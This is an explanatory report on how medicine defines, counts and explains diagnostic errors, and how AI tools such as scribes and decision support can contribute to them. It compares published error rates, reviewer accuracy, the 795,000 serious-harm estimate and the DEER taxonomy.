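# Using medicine's science of diagnostic error to classify and reduce AI errors in clinical care

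## What is a diagnostic error, and how can an AI tool take part in one?

A diagnostic error is a failure to work out what is wrong with a patient, to work it out in time, or to tell the patient. For more than two decades, researchers in patient safety, the study of harm caused by medical care, have looked for ways to define these errors, find them in patients' records, trace their causes and prevent them. Hospitals and clinics now also use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that feeds into diagnosis, such as reading scans, drafting doctors' notes and suggesting what a patient might have. AI tools make mistakes too, and the methods developed for clinicians' mistakes are an obvious starting point for studying them. Applying those methods to AI first requires deciding what counts as an error, and patient safety researchers have never agreed on that.

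### The stages of a diagnosis

"Diagnosis" can mean either the work of finding out what a patient has or the name given to the condition, and people tend to confuse the two. In 2005 Gordon Schiff and colleagues divided the work into seven stages. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, includes their list.

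Diagnosis starts with access and presentation, when the patient notices a symptom and gets to see someone about it. The clinician takes a history by asking what the patient feels, when it began and what came before, and then does a physical examination. Testing may follow, with blood samples or scans. At the assessment stage, the clinician weighs the possible explanations (the differential diagnosis) and settles on one, at least for now. Some patients then get a referral to a specialist. Follow-up includes reading results that arrive late and checking whether the patient got better.

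Breakdowns can occur at any of these seven stages. Singh (2016), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gives the example of an unreviewed test result that suggests cancer, a failure of follow-up by people who may have done everything else well. Breakdowns also tend to occur together. *Automated identification of diagnostic labelling errors in medicine* cites a review of primary care cases in which 43.7% of those with errors involved more than one type of breakdown. It also cites a review of cases from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, which found 5.9 process errors per case. Neither sample was random, so the figures don't describe the ordinary wrong diagnosis, but they make it unlikely that a single cause will explain most cases. The seven stages are also the headings of the DEER taxonomy, a standard checklist for locating breakdowns.

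### Five definitions

Mark Graber and colleagues published the oldest of the five definitions in 2005. It counts a diagnosis as an error if it was unintentionally made later than the available information allowed, if someone made another diagnosis before the right one, or if nobody ever made the right one. The key clause, which Zwaan and Singh (2015) quote in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, bases this judgment on "the eventual appreciation of more definitive information", such as a later scan or an autopsy. A diagnosis can therefore count as an error even if nobody did anything wrong, and Graber's group kept a category of "no-fault" errors for illnesses that appear in unusual ways and for patients who give misleading information.

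*Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* treats this as a weakness, because a case can count as an error even if nothing in the process failed. The definition is still used. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a 2026 study from a Swiss hospital, starts from Graber's wording but measures changes in diagnosis between admission and discharge instead of errors, partly because the word "error" sounds like a judgement on somebody.

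Schiff and colleagues' 2009 definition of diagnostic error covers "any mistake or failure in the diagnostic process" that leads to a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. The failure may occur in getting the patient seen promptly, eliciting or interpreting symptoms, weighing possible explanations or following up. A wrong diagnosis therefore doesn't count as an error if nothing in the process went wrong.

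Hardeep Singh, a physician who studies diagnosis at the Veterans Affairs medical center in Houston, added timing to the definition. He counts a case as an error if there was a "missed opportunity", meaning that somebody could have reached the right diagnosis, or reached it sooner, from what was known at that point. It counts whether or not the patient was harmed. Timing matters because an illness unfolds over days or years, so a doctor could have known less on Monday than was plain by Friday.

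Zwaan and Singh illustrate the point with a patient who has a cough, flu-like symptoms and a temperature of 37.9°C. Physician A diagnoses influenza. On day 3 the patient returns with a temperature of 38.9°C, and physician B orders a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. The pneumonia may have begun on day 1 without producing any sign that an examination could detect. In that case, the influenza diagnosis was wrong under Graber's definition because it came before the correct one, but there was no error under Singh's because physician A had no opportunity to detect the pneumonia. If physician A could have heard crackles in the patient's lungs but didn't listen, there was an error under both definitions.

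Real cases are rarely this clear. Zwaan and Singh also describe a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel and discussed it with her, and they agreed to try a constipation medicine first to avoid the radiation and cost of a CT scan. The medicine didn't work, and when she came back the next day, a scan showed a blockage that needed surgery. A panel of experts at a 2013 research meeting discussed whether this was an error. Most thought it was a delayed diagnosis if the signs had made a blockage likely from the start. If constipation had been much more likely, waiting could have been good practice. So to decide whether there was an "opportunity" in Singh's sense, a reviewer has to estimate how probable the illness looked at the time, while already knowing the final diagnosis.

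In 2015, a National Academies committee defined diagnostic error from the patient's perspective, as a failure either to reach "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The communication requirement was new. The committee reasoned that a correct diagnosis does not help a patient who never hears it. The first part of the definition is based on the result, not on how clinicians reached it, so careful doctors who follow every guideline can still make a diagnostic error. The committee accepted this and suggested that such cases could reveal the limits of medical knowledge.

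Singh called the committee's definition good for conceptual thinking but hard to apply in a clinic. The terms "accurate" and "timely" also have not been standardised, according to a glossary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency. In a brief on measurement, AHRQ notes that most conditions have no accepted figure for how long a diagnosis should take.

AHRQ's *Common Formats for Event Reporting* (2022), a standard form for describing incidents, uses the term "diagnostic safety event". An event has occurred if there were one or more missed opportunities "based on the information that existed at the time", or if an accurate diagnosis existed but nobody told the patient. The patient need not have been harmed. This definition combines Singh's test with the committee's point about communication. The term also avoids the word "error", which the agency's glossary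 associates with blame. Reviewers can grade the missed opportunity as definite, fairly certain or uncertain, whereas most research has required a yes or no.

The five definitions differ mostly in whether an error must have been avoidable. Graber's definition and the National Academies' can include errors that nobody could have avoided. Schiff's, Singh's and AHRQ's require that a clinician or the system could have done something differently, except that AHRQ's also includes any diagnosis that never reached the patient.

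### A faulty process and a wrong label

A distinction that the National Academies take from the physician David Newman-Toker makes much of this disagreement easier to follow. He separates process failures, which are faults in the diagnostic work such as a question not asked, a test not ordered or a result not read, from label failures, in which the patient receives a wrong diagnosis or none. When a process failure causes a label failure, he calls this a preventable diagnostic error, which is close to Singh's missed opportunity.

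A faulty diagnostic process and a wrong diagnosis can each occur without the other. A doctor may skip the chest examination, say "flu", and be right, because most such patients do have flu. A colleague may also catch the mistake. In the National Academies' example, a radiologist reports nothing significant on a chest X-ray, but the primary care clinician looks at the same image and spots something that needs follow-up. The National Academies call this a near miss because the process failed but the patient still got an accurate and timely explanation. A faultless work-up can also lead to a wrong diagnosis when a disease is in its early stages, since tests are imperfect and symptoms take time to appear.

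Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or an early death. Zwaan and Singh distinguish it from diagnostic error but warn against studying either in isolation, because a doctor who orders more tests to avoid missing disease will also overdiagnose more often.

The distinction matters for AI because much clinical software never names a disease. It contributes part of the diagnostic process, such as a note or a score, and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician.

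### The AI tools now in use

Five kinds of tool account for most of the AI that touches diagnosis.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Stages it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | An X-ray, CT scan, mammogram or other image | A mark on a suspicious area, a measurement or an alert | Testing |
| Risk score | Vital signs, test results and history from the patient's record | A number or a warning, for instance of early disease | Assessment, follow-up |
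| AI scribe | The conversation between clinician and patient | A draft of the clinical note | History |
| Decision support | A clinician's question, or the patient's record | Possible diagnoses, tests, treatments or warnings | Assessment, testing |
| Chatbot | A typed question from a clinician or a patient | An answer in ordinary prose | Access, assessment |

The types of AI tool overlap. A risk score is a form of decision support, and a doctor can use a general chatbot as decision support by typing in a case.

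Scribes, chatbots and much of the newer decision support run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for clinicians in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, explains that an LLM answers by predicting the most probable sequence of words. Where its training data are thin, the answer can be fluent but untrue, which is known as a hallucination. For example, a model might list side effects for a new antibiotic that no trial ever reported. The primer also warns that models can mishandle negation. If a patient has a cough but denies fever, a model may put too much weight on "cough" and too little on "denies", and so overestimate the likelihood of pneumonia. A small feature of the wording can therefore change a clinical suggestion, though the primer's examples are illustrations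 and come without error rates.

Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, nearly 80%, were imaging tools. These figures give little indication of how many hospitals use the tools.

There is a better figure for risk scores. The US government's health technology office, ASTP/ONC, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* adds that the survey had a 51% response rate and that the office's definition includes predictions of missed appointments as well as early detection of disease. The share of hospitals that use AI for diagnosis is therefore likely to be lower.

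Individual doctors' use of AI has grown fast. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Another 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that includes scribes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

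Later figures also show that many physicians use AI. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described a November survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions while doubting its accuracy.

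All of these rely on doctors' self-reports. Usage logs from one product avoid that problem. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises research on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that time. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, or more than 37 million. A tool can also shape a diagnosis without being asked for one, as an AI scribe does when a doctor relies on its note.

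### AI error, diagnostic error, harm

An AI error is an output that is wrong, unsupported or missing something needed, whether or not anyone acts on it. A diagnostic error concerns what the patient's clinicians concluded, when they concluded it and what they told the patient. Harm is what happens to the patient. *Framing diagnostic error* lists "misdiagnosis-related harms" as a separate term for the damage done when a real illness goes untreated or a patient is treated for an illness they don't have.

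An AI error does not always lead to a diagnostic error. An AI scribe may add a symptom that the patient never mentioned, and the doctor may delete it before signing the note. A diagnostic error may also cause no harm, as when a doctor names the wrong virus but the patient recovers just as quickly as with the right diagnosis. Harm does not prove that there was an error, because an illness that nobody could have recognised in time can still kill. A count of AI errors therefore does not measure how many patients were misdiagnosed or harmed.

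### The dizziness case

In a hypothetical case, a patient tells a doctor about dizziness that began suddenly. An AI scribe drafts the note and leaves out the sudden onset. Decision support software reads the note and ranks inner-ear disease first, and the doctor agrees. Six days later, the patient returns and is hospitalized with a stroke.

The missing detail matters because strokes typically begin abruptly, but it doesn't establish the diagnosis, since some inner-ear disorders do too. We assume for now that the dizziness was the first sign of the stroke.

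This is a diagnostic error by Graber's definition because the doctor diagnosed inner-ear disease before the right diagnosis was made, which is enough to meet that definition. The National Academies' definition gives the same result, because the patient left without an accurate explanation, and for an urgent illness the committee took "timely" to mean minutes to hours. Neither result depends on the AI, since both would be the same if the scribe had written a perfect note and the doctor had still chosen inner-ear disease.

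Schiff's definition requires a failure that led to the wrong label, which is harder to establish in this case. The incomplete note is a failure at the history stage, but the doctor was in the room and heard the patient. If the doctor remembered the sudden onset and thought it unimportant, the failure that led to the wrong label was in the assessment, and its omission from the note may have changed nothing. If the doctor had forgotten the sudden onset and trusted the note, the omission was part of the cause.

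Singh's test is whether the evidence at that visit gave enough reason to suspect a stroke and look further, and two competent reviewers could disagree about that. AHRQ's definition shares this test, but its form explicitly counts what the patient told the clinician as part of the key information available at the time. The sudden onset therefore counts even though nobody wrote it down.

The scribe's omission is an AI error under any of these interpretations. The software's ranking is also an AI error in the sense that it was wrong about the patient, although it was reasonable given the note. Whether the misdiagnosis harmed the patient depends on whether treatment during those six days would have limited the damage.

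If the dizziness instead came from the inner ear and the stroke was a separate event, the doctor's label was correct and there was no misdiagnosis. The scribe's omission is equally an AI error in both cases.

A later reviewer will usually start from the patient's record, which mentions dizziness but not how it began. The doctor's conclusion was reasonable given that record. The reviewer may well find no missed opportunity under Singh's definition, because the omission that contributed to the error also kept the evidence of it out of the record.

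## How does medicine count diagnostic errors, and why do its rates disagree?

Nobody keeps a register of diagnostic errors. A doctor who misses a disease usually doesn't know it at the time, so researchers look for the error afterwards in charts, autopsy reports, legal claims or billing data. Each source reveals only some of the errors. Published rates for hospital patients range from under 1% to 23%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and which patients they studied.

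### Reading the charts

Most of the rates below come from chart review, in which trained clinicians read a patient's record and judge whether somebody missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis. The usual tool is the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a set of 13 statements that Singh and colleagues developed. Reviewers score each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Most concern the diagnostic work, such as the first assessment and the use of tests, and reviewers use the 13th to give an overall verdict. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) counted a score of 5 or more on the 13th statement as an error, 3 or 4 as unsure and 2 or less as no error. Two internists scored each chart separately, and senior colleagues helped them settle the unsure and disputed cases.

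A chart shows when each result arrived and what the clinicians wrote about it, so reviewers can find errors that harmed nobody and see which step went wrong. But they miss anything that nobody wrote down, such as the sudden onset in the dizziness case. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) describes an experiment in which actors posing as patients visited general medicine clinics. The charts revealed only 5% of the costs from inappropriate tests and treatments. The paper also cites a prospective trial in which clinicians misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a common and harmless inner-ear disorder. That could mean 5 million wrong diagnoses a year in the US, and chart reviewers would miss most of them because the notes lack the relevant details.

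### Autopsies, claims and reports

An autopsy gives the firmest evidence of what disease a patient had, and it can reveal diseases that nobody suspected. But autopsy data leave out patients who survived or who died without being autopsied, and doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them. An autopsy also can't show whether anyone could have made the diagnosis earlier. The oldest US estimate, 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year from diagnostic error, came from autopsies. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, call it a "back-of-the-napkin" figure.

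Malpractice claims come with documents and expert opinions, and *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* recommends them as a source on the patient's point of view. But most harmed patients never sue, and few people sue over an error that did no lasting damage. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports that diagnostic errors account for 63% of claims against British general practitioners, but we can't calculate the share of consultations that go wrong from claims alone. Claims are more useful for estimating proportions, and Newman-Toker uses them to check what share of serious misdiagnosis-related harm happens to hospital inpatients, getting roughly 28% to 34%.

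Voluntary reports depend on staff noticing an error and taking the time to describe it. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues warn that these reports capture only a fraction of the events that record reviewers find and may miss serious ones. Patients know things that staff don't, including whether anyone explained the diagnosis to them and what another hospital found later. Newman-Toker therefore wants hospitals to ask patients some time after the visit. But patients can also be wrong, and many will never learn that their first diagnosis was mistaken.

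### Electronic triggers

Electronic triggers avoid the expense of reading every chart. They are rules that search a hospital's records for patterns that often follow a missed diagnosis, such as a move to intensive care more than a day after admission. Clinicians then read only the charts that match.

The choice of trigger matters. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, cite a study of 11 hospitals in which reviewers using a general-purpose trigger tool found nearly 1,000 adverse events but attributed only 10 of them to diagnostic errors. For their own study, at a large academic hospital in Boston, they chose triggers with diagnosis in mind. An automated search sorted 9,147 general medicine admissions into four groups, and pairs of reviewers read 675 of the charts, with a larger share from the groups at higher risk. They found harmful diagnostic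 errors in:

- 28.5% of patients who moved to intensive care at least 24 hours after admission
- 12.8% of those who died within 90 days
- 7.7% of those with other complications, such as a sudden decline
- 5.7% of those with none of these triggers

The two groups with the highest rates were small, though. Multiplying each group's rate by its size gives about 660 harmful errors among the 9,147 admissions. Only about 84 (13%) occurred in patients who died or went to intensive care, while nearly 250 occurred in patients with no trigger (an estimate based on six charts). A hospital that reviewed only deaths and intensive care transfers would find many errors per chart but miss most of the harmful ones.

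### SPADE: counting the return visits

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) uses billing or admission data instead of chart review. Researchers choose a symptom and a dangerous disease that can cause it, such as dizziness and stroke, then search the data for patients who went home with the symptom and soon came back with the disease. One such case could be a coincidence, but if there are many more than chance would produce, the excess suggests missed diagnoses.

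Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to SPADE in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*. From a 20% sample of Americans aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme, they took 302,837 admissions for ten emergency conditions and looked for an earlier emergency department visit that had ended with the patient going home. SPADE is limited to particular symptoms, but they counted visits for any complaint because dangerous diseases can cause unusual symptoms.

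They then estimated how many of these visits had nothing to do with the later illness. They assigned random dates to other Medicare patients with a similar level of health risk and checked how many had gone home from an emergency department shortly before that date. With a 30-day window, the figures for stroke are:

- 11,884 of 122,289 stroke admissions, or 9.7%, followed an emergency visit that ended with the patient going home.
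- 4.0% of the comparison patients had such a visit before their random date.
- 9.7% − 4.0% = 5.7%, or about 7,000 strokes in the sample.

Without the subtraction, about four in ten of the suspicious visits would have been false leads. The rate also depends on the length of the window. The study's headline rate, 3.2% for all ten conditions together, uses a 9-day window. It rises to 4.0% at 14 days and 5.3% at 30.

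Even the 5.7% may include visits without an error. A patient might have come in with an infection, been diagnosed correctly and then had a stroke that the infection made more likely. Lin and colleagues cite a Michigan study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, whose researchers thought the clot was probably absent at some first visits. They call the errors "potential" diagnostic errors for this reason.

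Their method also misses some errors. They left out visits on the day of the admission or the day before, because many of those are transfers between hospitals. Patients who went home and died there don't appear, and neither do patients whom the first hospital admitted with the wrong diagnosis. A researcher using SPADE to study dizziness and stroke could count the dizziness case whatever the note said, but only as another return visit, and couldn't tell whether that doctor had made an error.

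### Comparing the published rates

Marx and colleagues reviewed 347 internal medicine admissions at five Swiss hospitals, in random order, and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15%. They note that this is about double the 7% from the Boston study, which used similar methods. They suggest the gap may be due to their review process, a broader definition of error and a larger share of patients with cognitive or psychiatric disorders.

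A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the Boston figure of 7.2% counts only errors that caused harm, while the Swiss figure of 15% counts all errors. In the Swiss study, 43 of 347 patients (12.4%) had a harmful error. For Boston, BMJ Group's press release *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers* gives the number of errors of any kind in each risk group, 160 in total. Weighted to represent all 9,147 admissions, those counts imply that roughly 19% of patients had an error. The Boston reviewers therefore seem to have found a slightly higher rate of errors than the Swiss reviewers but judged a much smaller share of them harmful.

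Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define harm. The Swiss reviewers counted inconvenience or dissatisfaction as minor harm, while the mildest category in Boston was mild symptoms or a short loss of function. Without the minor cases, the Swiss rate falls to 10%. The rates of the most severe harm are similar, at 1.4% in Switzerland and 1.1% in Boston, though the Swiss figure is based on only five patients. This fits Newman-Toker's view that death and permanent disability are much easier to define consistently than error.

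Patient selection explains other gaps. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues published a review in 2024 of 2,428 records from 29 US academic hospitals, all from patients who had died, gone to intensive care or both. They found a diagnostic error in 23.0% of patients and a harmful one in 17.8%. Jeffrey Schnipper, a co-author, said in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study "does not tell us the overall frequency" of errors in hospitals. Results are close when the patients are similar. According to Dalal and colleagues, Auerbach's group found harmful errors in 26% of patients who moved to intensive care at least a day after admission, compared with 28.5% in Boston.

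Differences in which patients were selected can't fully explain why the rates disagree. Raffel, Kantor and colleagues (2020) studied patients who returned to an academic hospital within seven days of going home, a group in which one would expect many missed diagnoses. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* reports that only 5.6% of the 391 cases had an error during the first stay, about a third of the Swiss rate for ordinary admissions. Both studies used the Safer Dx approach. The hospitals may really have differed, or the reviewers may have used different thresholds for what counts as an error.

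Singh's estimate uses a different unit, the number of adults affected. He and his colleagues combined three observational studies and calculated that 5.08% of US adults, about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Newman-Toker counts errors per visit and, from an average rate of 6.2%, estimates about 75 million errors a year across all settings. The totals differ by a factor of about six, although the percentages are similar.

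| Study | Patients | Any error | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | 347 internal medicine admissions, Switzerland | 15% | 12.4% |
| Dalal and colleagues | 9,147 general medicine admissions, Boston (675 reviewed) | about 19% (calculated from the published counts) | 7.2% |
| Auerbach and colleagues | 2,428 patients who died or went to intensive care, US | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Raffel and colleagues | 391 readmissions within seven days, US | 5.6% | – |
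| Singh and colleagues | US adults in outpatient care, per year | 5.08% | – |

The definition of a delay can change an error rate even more than these differences in patients. Newman-Toker notes that in cancer studies that count a delay of less than a month as an error, the error rate can exceed 50%, and fewer than 1% of the errors lead to serious harm. When studies count only delays of more than six months, the error rate can fall below 10%, but 25–50% or more of the errors lead to serious harm.

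### When reviewers get it wrong

Reviewers make mistakes of their own, and these distort the rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that reviewers recognise, and specificity is the share of error-free cases that they correctly clear. If p is the true error rate, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 charts contain an error, and that reviewers have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. They find 35 of the 50 real errors. They also wrongly flag 5% of the other 950 charts, an average of 47.5. The observed error rate is therefore 8.25% instead of 5%, and 58% of the flagged cases are false. Error-free charts are so common that even this small false alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

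In a high-risk group, the same reviewers would underestimate the error rate instead. If the true rate were 25%, they would report about 21%, because they would miss more errors than they falsely flagged. Imperfect review therefore makes the groups' error rates look closer than they are.

Published values for the original 12-question Safer Dx instrument are worse than those in the example. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* reports a test on 389 primary care records, of which 129 contained errors that earlier reviewers had identified. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 90%, and 78% of the flagged records contained real errors. But a third of the test records contained an error. If only 5% had, the observed rate would have been 13%, and only about 27% of the flagged records would have contained real errors.

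Rearranging the formula gives the true rate from the observed one, but only if the sensitivity and specificity apply to the study in question, and often they don't. With a specificity of 90%, reviewers would flag about 10% of charts even if no errors existed, so the 5.6% that Raffel and colleagues found must have come from reviewers with a higher specificity. There is also no independent standard to test reviewers against. In the Safer Dx test, the "true" answers were earlier reviewers' judgments.

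What researchers can measure is agreement. The two Swiss reviewers agreed on 86% of charts, which sounds high, but most charts contain no error, so two people who nearly always answered "no error" would agree most of the time as well. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa in the Swiss study was 0.43, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. Marx and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.84, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently and suits rare outcomes better. The raw counts are easier to interpret than either number. The two reviewers agreed there was an error in only 18 of the 347 charts and disagreed about 48. After discussion with senior colleagues, the group classified 32 of those 48 as errors. The error rate would have been 5% if the group had rejected every disputed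 case and 19% if it had accepted them all.

In Boston, the kappa was 0.52 between individual reviewers and 0.87 between each pair's consensus and an expert panel. Dalal and colleagues conclude that talking through the cases is the most important step. Discussion probably removes careless mistakes, but the panel members had the earlier reviewers' forms, so their agreement wasn't independent. Reviewers who all know the outcome may also share a hindsight bias.

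Judging whether an error was preventable is harder still. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked 14 trained internists to review 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals for medical errors of every kind. The reviewers rated almost 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After accounting for how long the patients would otherwise have lived and how much the reviewers' ratings varied, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with the best possible care.

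Newman-Toker would give up this kind of judgment. He argues that if deaths from misdiagnosis fall after a hospital introduces a safety measure, the extra deaths before it were preventable. That is a sounder test than opinion, but it only works once somebody has found a measure that helps, and it can't identify which patients the measure saved.

### Where the figure of 795,000 comes from

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of misdiagnosed dangerous diseases. The researchers multiplied the number of new cases of each disease by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability.

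Hospital data showed about 952,000 strokes a year, and clinical studies suggested that doctors initially miss 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. To estimate how many missed strokes cause serious harm, the researchers started with five studies covering many diseases, in which 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. A missed stroke does more damage than the average missed disease, so they raised this rate using a severity weight from malpractice claims. The weight for stroke is about 1.8, which means that about 56% of missed strokes, or 94,000 a year, lead to serious harm.

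The researchers did the same for 14 other diseases. They chose vascular events, infections and cancers because these cause most of the serious harm in malpractice claims. The 15 diseases together accounted for 403,000 serious harms. Other diseases in the three categories had no error rates, so the researchers used the category averages, which brought the count to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had found that the three categories account for 75.8% of serious harms from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get a total for all diseases of 795,000, made up of 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities. Their plausible range for the total is 598,000 to 1,023,000.

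All of these calculations use the 30.8%, so an error in it changes the total. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues reviewed the five studies behind it. Four of them probably push the estimate up. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall a diagnostic error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. Another two used triggers to select charts, which also favours harmful cases. The fifth, based on voluntary reports, probably gave too low a figure.

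They also questioned the count of cases. The main analysis includes diseases that a hospital listed as a patient's second diagnosis, and applies the same harm rate to them as to main diagnoses. But American hospitals have financial reasons to list many secondary diagnoses, and a disease that killed or disabled the patient would probably be listed first. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which the editorialists consider closer to the truth. Autopsy studies also support the lower total. Misdiagnosis would account for 14.1% of all US deaths under the higher estimate and 9.8% under the lower one, while hospital autopsy studies suggest 8.4%. The comparison is rough because the autopsies covered only people who died in hospital.

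Both totals count patients whose disease was missed and then did serious harm, even if a prompt diagnosis would have made no difference, so neither measures preventable deaths and disabilities. To find out how much difference a prompt diagnosis makes, researchers need to compare these patients with similar ones who got the right diagnosis the first time, and those are hard to find. Lin and colleagues found that patients with bleeding inside the skull were less likely to die if an emergency department had sent them home shortly before (31.5% against 37.5%). This is because mild bleeds are easier to miss and less likely to kill. The review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* found no consistent link between diagnostic errors and higher mortality in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

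### The dispute over emergency departments

In 2022 AHRQ published a systematic review of diagnostic errors in emergency departments (Newman-Toker et al.). It estimated that diagnostic errors occur in 5.7% of US emergency visits and serious harm in 0.3%. That came to more than 7.4 million misdiagnosed patients a year, 2.6 million of whom suffered an adverse event. The figures attracted a lot of press and political attention.

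Lin and colleagues, most of whom work in emergency medicine, object that the overall figures come from four small studies, none of them American. The samples also weren't typical of emergency visits. One study covered patients who made unscheduled returns, another covered patients in high-acuity areas, where the sickest patients go, and a third used incident reports. Diagnostic errors could easily be more common in these groups than among emergency patients in general.

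Their own estimate of 3.2% can't directly replace the 5.7% for all visits, because they counted errors only among patients admitted with one of ten dangerous diseases. Rates for single diseases are easier to compare. The 795,000 estimate used a rate of 17.5% for missed strokes, taken from the AHRQ review. That is about three times the 5.7% that Lin and colleagues found for stroke with their 30-day window. For spinal abscess, Newman-Toker and colleagues used a rate of 62.1% from earlier work. The rate in the Medicare data, with a 9-day window, was 15.6%.

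Part of this gap must come from the Medicare study's design, which leaves out early returns and patients admitted with the wrong diagnosis. Lin and colleagues therefore go further than their data allow when they conclude that several conditions leave "limited room for improvement". A threefold difference for stroke would also matter a good deal for the total of 795,000 serious harms, since stroke contributes more of them than any other named disease.

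Newman-Toker's 2025 article defends estimates of this size, mainly by arguing that studies that look back through records undercount errors. He cites two studies by one research group at the same two academic hospitals. When the group followed emergency patients forward and telephoned them afterwards, it found 18 times as many diagnostic adverse events, and 27 times the mortality from misdiagnosis, as when it reviewed charts selected by triggers. This is a serious point against relying on charts, although the evidence comes from a single group.

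He also argues that the rates agree across settings, at 5.2% in emergency departments, 6.3% in primary care and 7.2% among hospital inpatients. This argument is weaker because the 7.2%, which is the Boston figure, covers only harmful errors. The corresponding figure for all errors is closer to 19%. Neither side can cite a study that followed a large random sample of American emergency patients after they went home, which could settle the overall rate.

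## How does medicine explain why a diagnosis went wrong?

To decide what to change, a hospital needs to know why a particular diagnosis went wrong, which an error rate doesn't show. Investigators may look for the step that failed, a flaw in the doctor's thinking, or conditions at the hospital that made the mistake likely. The same case can have a different explanation under each approach, and two people using the same approach often disagree.

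### Locating the step that failed

The DEER (Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research) taxonomy lists what can go wrong at each of the seven stages of diagnosis. An investigator first picks the stage and then the specific failure.

Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, used the taxonomy to classify 583 errors. They asked doctors to describe three diagnostic errors that they had made or seen. Nearly two-thirds of the reports came from doctors attending a hospital lecture on the subject, who had 10 to 12 minutes to write them down. Five of the cases show how the coding works:

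| Correct diagnosis | What the doctor reported | DEER category |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | Colleagues assumed the bleeding came from haemorrhoids; there were many patients to see | Assessment: failure to consider the diagnosis |
| Thyroid cancer | A trainee ordered only hormone tests for a lump, and they came back normal | Tests: failure to order a needed test (a biopsy) |
| Kidney failure | Staff mislabelled blood samples from two patients with the same name | Tests: sample mix-up |
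| Pulmonary embolism | Doctors took sudden breathlessness for a return of the patient's pneumonia | Assessment: too much weight on a competing diagnosis |
| Appendicitis | The history was incomplete, and a radiologist who specialised in ultrasound saw nothing on the CT scan | History: inaccurate or misinterpreted (main failure); Tests: misread scan (secondary) |

Testing accounted for 44% of the errors, assessment for 32%, and history and physical examination for 10% each. The testing stage covers everything from ordering a test to acting on the result, so a doctor who never follows up an abnormal report has made a testing error in this scheme.

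The main failures varied by disease. In 46% of the missed pulmonary embolisms, the main failure was that nobody considered the diagnosis in time. For cancers, the most common failures were not ordering a needed test (15%) and misreading a scan or laboratory sample (14%). Reminding clinicians to consider a diagnosis might therefore help with missed embolisms, but it would do little for a cancer that a radiologist had overlooked.

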